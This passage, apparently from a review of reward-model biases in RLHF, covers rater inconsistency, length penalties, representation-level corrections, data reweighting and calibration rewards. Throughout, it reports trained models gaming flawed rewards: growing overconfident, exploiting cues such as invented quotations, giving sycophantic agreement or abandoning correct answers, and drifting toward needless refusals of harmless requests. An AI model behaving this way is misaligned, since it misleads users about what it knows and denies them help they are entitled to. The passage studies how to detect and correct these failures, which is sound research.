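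Ghafouri and colleagues have more direct evidence of unstable ratings. In another dataset, one person rated the same exchange, in which a chatbot answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Among pairs of *PluriHarms* prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. Traits such as age, education and politics barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers can't screen out inconsistent raters with a questionnaire about those traits.

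Consistency is not accuracy, however. A rater who always picks the longer answer would pass every repeat test.

### Training, time and pay

Knowing a subject and knowing how to judge answers about it are separate skills. *SciArena*'s raters had both skills, and they judged best of the groups discussed here. Training may matter even where no professional knowledge seems necessary. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers agreed poorly with trained experts on how empathic the messages were, with a median of 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and they tended to rate the messages too highly. None of these studies randomly assigned raters to training, so its effect remains uncertain.

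The case for more time is simpler, because raters can't catch errors in passages they haven't read. In half of the lawyers' comparisons, one answer was longer than the other by about 600 words or more, and reading the extra words alone would take longer than the median comparison lasted. The lawyers saw each answer in two comparisons, though, so they didn't have to read everything afresh. Slower lawyers picked the answer meant to be better more often, 71% of the time against 65%, but here too that answer was the longer one.

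Experts' time is expensive. Yang and colleagues value the lawyers' work at $125 an hour for those recruited through a data company and $1,000 an hour for those at large firms, many of whose hours were donated. At the lower rate, a two-minute comparison costs about $4 and a ten-minute one about $21, so a developer with a fixed budget who wants careful reading can buy only about a fifth as many comparisons. Paying by the hour, as the 2020 summarisation project did, may discourage rushing, but none of these studies tested different ways of paying.

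As an inexpensive check, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing raters 5% to 8% of their items twice. In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Developers can also keep the strength of each preference instead of reducing it to a win or loss, since slight preferences proved unstable.

Developers can ask experts to score accuracy and safety alongside each choice, as MOOVE does. Elhassan and colleagues used these scores to reverse any vote where the clinician had rated the rejected answer higher on accuracy or harmlessness. This would change at most about 6% of votes in the 5,168 comparisons with full data. It would not change ties or correct errors the clinician had missed.

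## Attempts to remove the biases from the reward

Careful raters are expensive, and even experts can share a bias, so developers often try to correct the reward instead. The simplest correction is to subtract points for length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that this penalty shortened the model's answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and got more factual questions wrong.

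### The length-penalty experiment

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small Meta model, with Skywork's Llama 8B reward model, one of the five in which Fein and colleagues had found a heavy penalty on hedges. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), draws several answers to each prompt, here four, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The reward was

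reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. The team did four runs of 600 steps at each setting, or twelve in all. They then tested the models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 open questions from TriviaQA, a trivia test. For each trivia question, the model also stated the probability that its answer was right.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
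|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

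Without a penalty, accuracy and confidence on the trivia questions hardly changed, so the penalty, not RLHF in general, caused the damage. At λ = 8, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower than without a penalty and confidence was 4 points higher, so most of the extra overconfidence came from the drop in accuracy. Sycophancy showed no clear trend.

The size of the loss in accuracy is uncertain. At λ = 8, the 95% confidence interval for trivia accuracy runs from 29% to 52%, compared with 53% to 58% without a penalty, so the four runs probably varied widely. With so few runs, the signs of overconfidence at λ = 4 could barely be distinguished from chance.

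The larger penalty was also severe. An answer lost 4 points for being 50 tokens longer than another, and under the Bradley–Terry model, 98% of raters would choose an answer that scores 4 points higher. Training without a penalty had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, so there was little length bias to remove. Some of the damage may have come from overcorrection.

Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence, which they call reward bias substitution. They did not test whether the reward model scored the more confident answers higher during this training, although its lower scores for hedged answers make that plausible. They also did not count refusals, and they tried only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

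### Why removing one cue can strengthen another

A length penalty also penalises anything that makes answers longer, including hedges. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes up about ten tokens, so it lowers the reward by 0.8 points at λ = 8. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.8 points corresponds to 69% of raters preferring the answer without the hedge.

The formula for the best policy gives a general rule. If developers subtract a small amount c for each token, the average of any other feature g changes by about

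−β × c × Cov(g, length)

where the covariance is across the policy's answers to the same prompt. If hedged answers tend to be longer, the covariance between hedging and length is positive, and the penalty makes hedges rarer. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that models do write longer, more qualified answers when they are unsure.

A length penalty could also encourage sycophancy. The researchers analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a personal dispute. After adjustment for the model and the prompt, answers that an AI judge labelled as taking the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the training experiment, the length penalty didn't clearly increase sycophancy, perhaps because the model already gave in to most objections.

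Removing one bias from the reward can strengthen the effect of another, even an unrelated one, if the amount of selection stays fixed. Suppose a reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, which vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 answers will, on average, be about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean on each. If developers remove length from the reward, the highest-scoring answer will be about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean on both confidence and quality, so it will be better but also sound more confident.

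It is hard to predict which cue a policy will exploit next, because a reward model can have many flaws. An audit of the same Skywork model, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, tested 17 features and found 10 that the model rewarded but a stronger AI judge disfavoured, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. When Miao and colleagues (2025) tested a length penalty of the same form on other models, the policies drifted towards over-cautious refusals instead.

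### What a fixed test set cannot show

Developers often check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, for example by counting how often it ranks the better of two answers higher. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can reliably show whether a bias was removed or moved elsewhere. This holds even if the score uses the true quality of every answer in the set.

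The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same, and changes only the language model that developers go on to train. Suppose the reward again adds up length, confidence and quality, and the correction removes length. If these features follow a bell curve in the starting model's answers, then at β = 1 the correction changes the average of each remaining feature by minus its correlation with length:

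| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but more confident ones |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias relocated |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every test score is the same in all four rows, because the test answers and the scores they receive are the same. The outcomes differ because they depend on how the features occur together in the starting model's own answers, which aren't in the test set.

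Confidence rises in the two middle rows of the table, but it falls in the published proof. Lamparth and colleagues count any change in another unwanted cue as relocation, even a decrease. This is broader than the ordinary meaning of "relocation", but the argument works whether confidence rises or falls.

Developers have to examine what the policy writes after training, with and without the correction, to tell the outcomes apart. They need to measure both the true quality of the writing and the other unwanted cues. This is sufficient almost by the researchers' definition of the outcomes, but it is hard in practice to find a trustworthy measure of quality and a complete list of cues. The researchers recommend testing each correction on at least two different starting models, with best-of-N or a short training run, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They also ask developers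 to report how much the correction changes the spread of the scores, because halving all the scores has the same effect on training as halving β. Even a correction that passes these tests may have shifted pressure to a cue that nobody measured.

Fixed tests are still useful as a rough guide. In one experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, researchers trained ten reward models, optimised policies against them, and used the other reward models to judge the quality of each policy's answers. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench correlated with answer quality at 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO.

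### Thirty published methods

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to reduce biases in preference training. In five, true performance fell in at least one setting. Another 12 reported better answers after training but measured too few other cues to rule out that the bias had moved to a different cue. The remaining 13 did not isolate how the correction affected the trained policy's quality. None of the 30 measured whether the policy had become more confident.

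The review shows that nobody collected the evidence needed to certify the methods, by a standard newer than most of the papers. It doesn't show that the methods failed. Even among the five with a recorded failure, results were often mixed. When Singhal and colleagues balanced their data so that longer answers had no advantage, the resulting policy beat the ordinary one 57% of the time on Stack Exchange questions but only 44% of the time on the synthetic RLCD data.

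Two of the five failures come from the reviewers' own tests. In one, Lamparth and colleagues tested a method by Huang and colleagues (2025), which fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts the curve's value from each score. They applied it to five reward models and used each one to pick the best of 64 answers to each prompt. The average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts together, but rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, among answers to the same prompt.

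The two measures can disagree because some prompts get both long answers and high scores. Subtracting the overall curve removes that pattern, but it can also penalise longer answers to a prompt where length had little effect on the score. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning both compare answers to the same prompt, so a correction has to work within each prompt. The changes in answer quality were mostly small, but with AllenAI's reward model, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

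### Removing a direction from the reward model

The other re-tested method changes the reward model's internal calculations. A reward model converts an answer into successive lists of numbers, called activations, and computes the score from the final list. To reduce the penalty on hedges, Fein and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They write each answer in two ways, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12" and "The answer is 12".
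2. They run both versions through the reward model and record the final activations.
3. They average the activations of the hedged answers, subtract the average for the direct answers, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that separates hedged answers from direct ones.
4. For each new answer, with activations h, they compute the score from h − α × (p·h) × p instead of h.

The product p·h measures how far the answer's activations, h, extend along the hedging direction, p. Setting α to 1 removes that component completely, and a smaller α removes part of it. In a typical reward model, the score is a weighted sum of the final activations, w·h, so the correction changes it by −α × (p·h) × (w·p). The change is large only if the activations extend far along the hedging direction and the reward model gives that direction a lot of weight. The method requires no retraining,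 and developers can remove several directions at once after making them perpendicular to one another.

To test for length bias, the researchers used short and padded versions of correct solutions to school mathematics problems. They measured how often each reward model preferred a correct solution to a wrong one. The short solutions averaged 171 words, the padded ones 477 and the wrong ones 184. OpenAssistant's older reward model did no better than chance when the correct solution was short, but usually preferred it when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias, choosing the wrong solution more often when the correct one was padded than when it was short.

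The developers of those newer models had curated their training data to remove the preference for length, which for the Skywork models meant selecting 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million. The curation apparently went too far in some cases. A reader may reasonably dislike a correct solution nearly three times as long as necessary, but it is still better than a wrong one. Removing the length direction reduced the error in both the old and new models.

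The correction also worked outside mathematics. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between length and score in OpenAssistant's model fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In the best-of-64 tests, four of the five corrected reward models chose better answers to general prompts than their original versions did, but AllenAI's corrected model won only 46% of comparisons. Average accuracy on school mathematics rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, entirely because OpenAssistant's model improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other models barely changed. Lamparth and Fein worked on both papers, so these tests are not independent.

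Removing the hedging direction reduced the penalty on hedges in all five reward models. The corrected models tended to score the direct version of an answer higher when they had ranked the right answer first, and the hedged version higher when they had not. Position bias, the tendency to prefer an option because of its place in a list, also fell in three of the five models.

Removing a whole direction can discard useful information. Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and tested whether the reward models preferred higher confidence when the answer was right. For Skywork's Qwen 8B model, removing the whole direction raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork's Llama model, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half the direction left the correlation unchanged. Developers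 therefore need answers that have been checked for correctness to decide how much to remove.

Overall accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than one percentage point after each correction. The researchers' statistical test counted any loss under 5 points as acceptable. That margin is generous, because the top five models on the leaderboard differ by only about 5 points.

The method did not work well on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The five models switched to the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing an agreement direction could not reduce this without making the models worse at accepting correct suggestions or causing other losses. This is probably because agreement looks much the same whether the user is right or wrong, so subtracting a score for agreement affects both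 cases. The researchers also classify the preference for particular models' house styles as resistant to the method, because it is entangled with content and may have several sources that vary by prompt.

### The smallest penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that applies only when the user holds a false belief. They ask which policy stays as close as possible to the ordinary RLHF policy, measured by KL divergence, while agreeing with the user no more often than the base policy does. They prove that there is exactly one. Developers can reach it by subtracting λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with the false belief, where

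λ = max{0, (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)}

Here m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) over the base policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already makes agreement rarer and the penalty is zero.

In the earlier example, every agreeing answer scores 1, nine corrections in ten score 0 and the tenth scores 2. At β = 1, m₁ is 2.72 and m₀ is 1.64, so the smallest sufficient penalty is 0.51, which lowers agreement from 62% to the base policy's 50%. At β = 3, the few excellent corrections outweigh the agreeing answers, so no penalty is needed. In both cases, the order among the corrections stays the same, so training still favours the clearest ones.

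The penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy but doesn't remove what the base policy already had. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues describe a version with one λ for all prompts, which limits agreement only on average.

Both versions depend on a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and small detection errors can have large effects under strong optimisation. Suppose agreeing answers score 1, corrections score 0, and the base policy produces each half the time. At β = 10, the right penalty is 1. If the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten, those answers keep their full reward, and training multiplies their odds by about 22,000. The policy then agrees with the user more than 99.9% of the time, almost always in a form that the detector misses.

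Shapira and colleagues point out that agreement is often implicit, which makes such errors likely. They have not tested their penalty in training. The closest evidence comes from Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who used a reward model's activations to compute a sycophancy score and subtracted it from the reward. Best-of-N sampling with the adjusted reward produced less sycophantic feedback. Lamparth and colleagues note that this test did not measure whether the selected answers were otherwise as good.

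Even a penalty that changes the model as little as possible, measured by KL divergence, can affect cues it doesn't target. In the Reddit data, answers that took the user's side were shorter, so penalising them would tend to make a model's replies longer.

### Reweighting the training data

Developers can also correct the comparisons that a reward model learns from. In *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026), Wang and colleagues reweighted each comparison according to its estimated effect on the bias. They started with a Gemma 2 9B reward model trained on about 75,000 Skywork comparisons, then sampled many slightly altered versions of the model that still fitted the data well.

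If the versions of a reward model that fit a comparison better also do worse on a test, giving that comparison more weight should make the retrained model worse on the test. The researchers estimated this effect for every comparison on three parts of RM-Bench, in which the right answer's style is more elaborate than the wrong one's, the same or plainer. They then solved for the weights that should improve the model where style favours the wrong answer, accepting worse results where it favours the right one. When a weight came out negative, they swapped the winner and loser of that comparison. They then trained a new reward model on the reweighted data.

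A finer version set separate goals for chat, code, mathematics, dangerous requests, and harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over five runs.

| | Original weights | Three goals | Fifteen goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style favours the right answer | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Same style | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Style favours the wrong answer | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
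| RM-Bench average | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With three goals, the reward model relied much less on style, but its average accuracy did not improve. It became more accurate in cases where relying on style had caused errors, but lost as much accuracy in cases where style had helped.

The worst side effect was on harmless requests, where the model's accuracy at preferring a full answer to a refusal fell from 96% to 52% when the answer was more elaborate. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training comparisons in which a short refusal had lost to an answer more than twice as long. The method had treated many of these as evidence of length bias and reduced their average weight to 0.27. When the researchers restored the weights to 1 and retrained, the drop in accuracy shrank from 44 points to 13, and the improvement against misleading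 style remained. Correcting the data has the practical advantage that developers can read the comparisons responsible for a side effect.

Reweighting by length alone did far worse, so the method did more than penalise long answers. The weights also improved smaller and larger Gemma models, by 16.0 and 13.6 points where style favoured the wrong answer, but improved Llama 3.1 8B by only 2.8 points. Estimating the effects took about 2,000 hours on high-end processors.

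The evidence has two main gaps. The researchers used RM-Bench both to set their goals and to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark was a fresh test. They also did not train a policy with the corrected reward model. The problem with harmless requests suggests that a policy might exploit this model by giving short refusals where it should answer.

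### Rewards for correct answers and accurate confidence

All these corrections start from human or AI preferences. Where a program can check the answer, developers can instead reward correctness directly, so a confident tone alone does not raise the reward. Shapira and colleagues point out that if such a reward still favours agreement over accuracy, developers have specified the check badly. In two of the 2026 experiments, rewards from program checks did better than those from AI judges, producing higher accuracy in Kenton and colleagues' experiment and avoiding the inflated approval in Zhou's.

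A partial check can bring the old problem back. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues, in which a weak language model checked answers against a rubric. During training, the share of criteria it newly marked as met that stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Adding a style correction to a correctness reward can also cause problems. Lamparth and colleagues cite another study in which a constant length penalty caused reasoning models' working to collapse.

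Correctness rewards also give a model no reason to admit doubt. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. The reward is the same whether the model states the guess with certainty or says it is guessing. *The Alignment Paradox* found that confident errors were much more common after training that included automatic checks, although preference training may have contributed.

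A reward can encourage accurate confidence if it compares the stated probability with the outcome. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let s be the model's stated probability of being right. One such reward is

c − (s − c)²

If the model's true chance of being right is p, its average reward is highest when its stated confidence s equals p. With a 70% chance, it earns 0.49 on average by stating 70%, 0.40 by stating 100% and 0.45 by stating 50%. When the model states its confidence accurately, it earns p² on average, so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the first c, which rewards correctness, it could earn the maximum reward by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence.

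Leng and colleagues' PPO-M and PPO-C (2025) reduced overconfidence without requiring answers to be checked for correctness, but they can reward a model for expressing confidence in a wrong answer that is well written. The squared-error reward avoids this problem, but it requires an answer key and confidence stated as a number. To apply it to ordinary prose, developers would also have to decide what probability a phrase such as "I think" conveys.

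Many of the qualities that human comparisons now shape, such as tone and style, have no checkable answers. Developers can still use questions that do have them to test whether a correction to the reward has done harm elsewhere. The choice of questions matters, because in the length-penalty experiment, MMLU scores alone would have shown no loss of accuracy.
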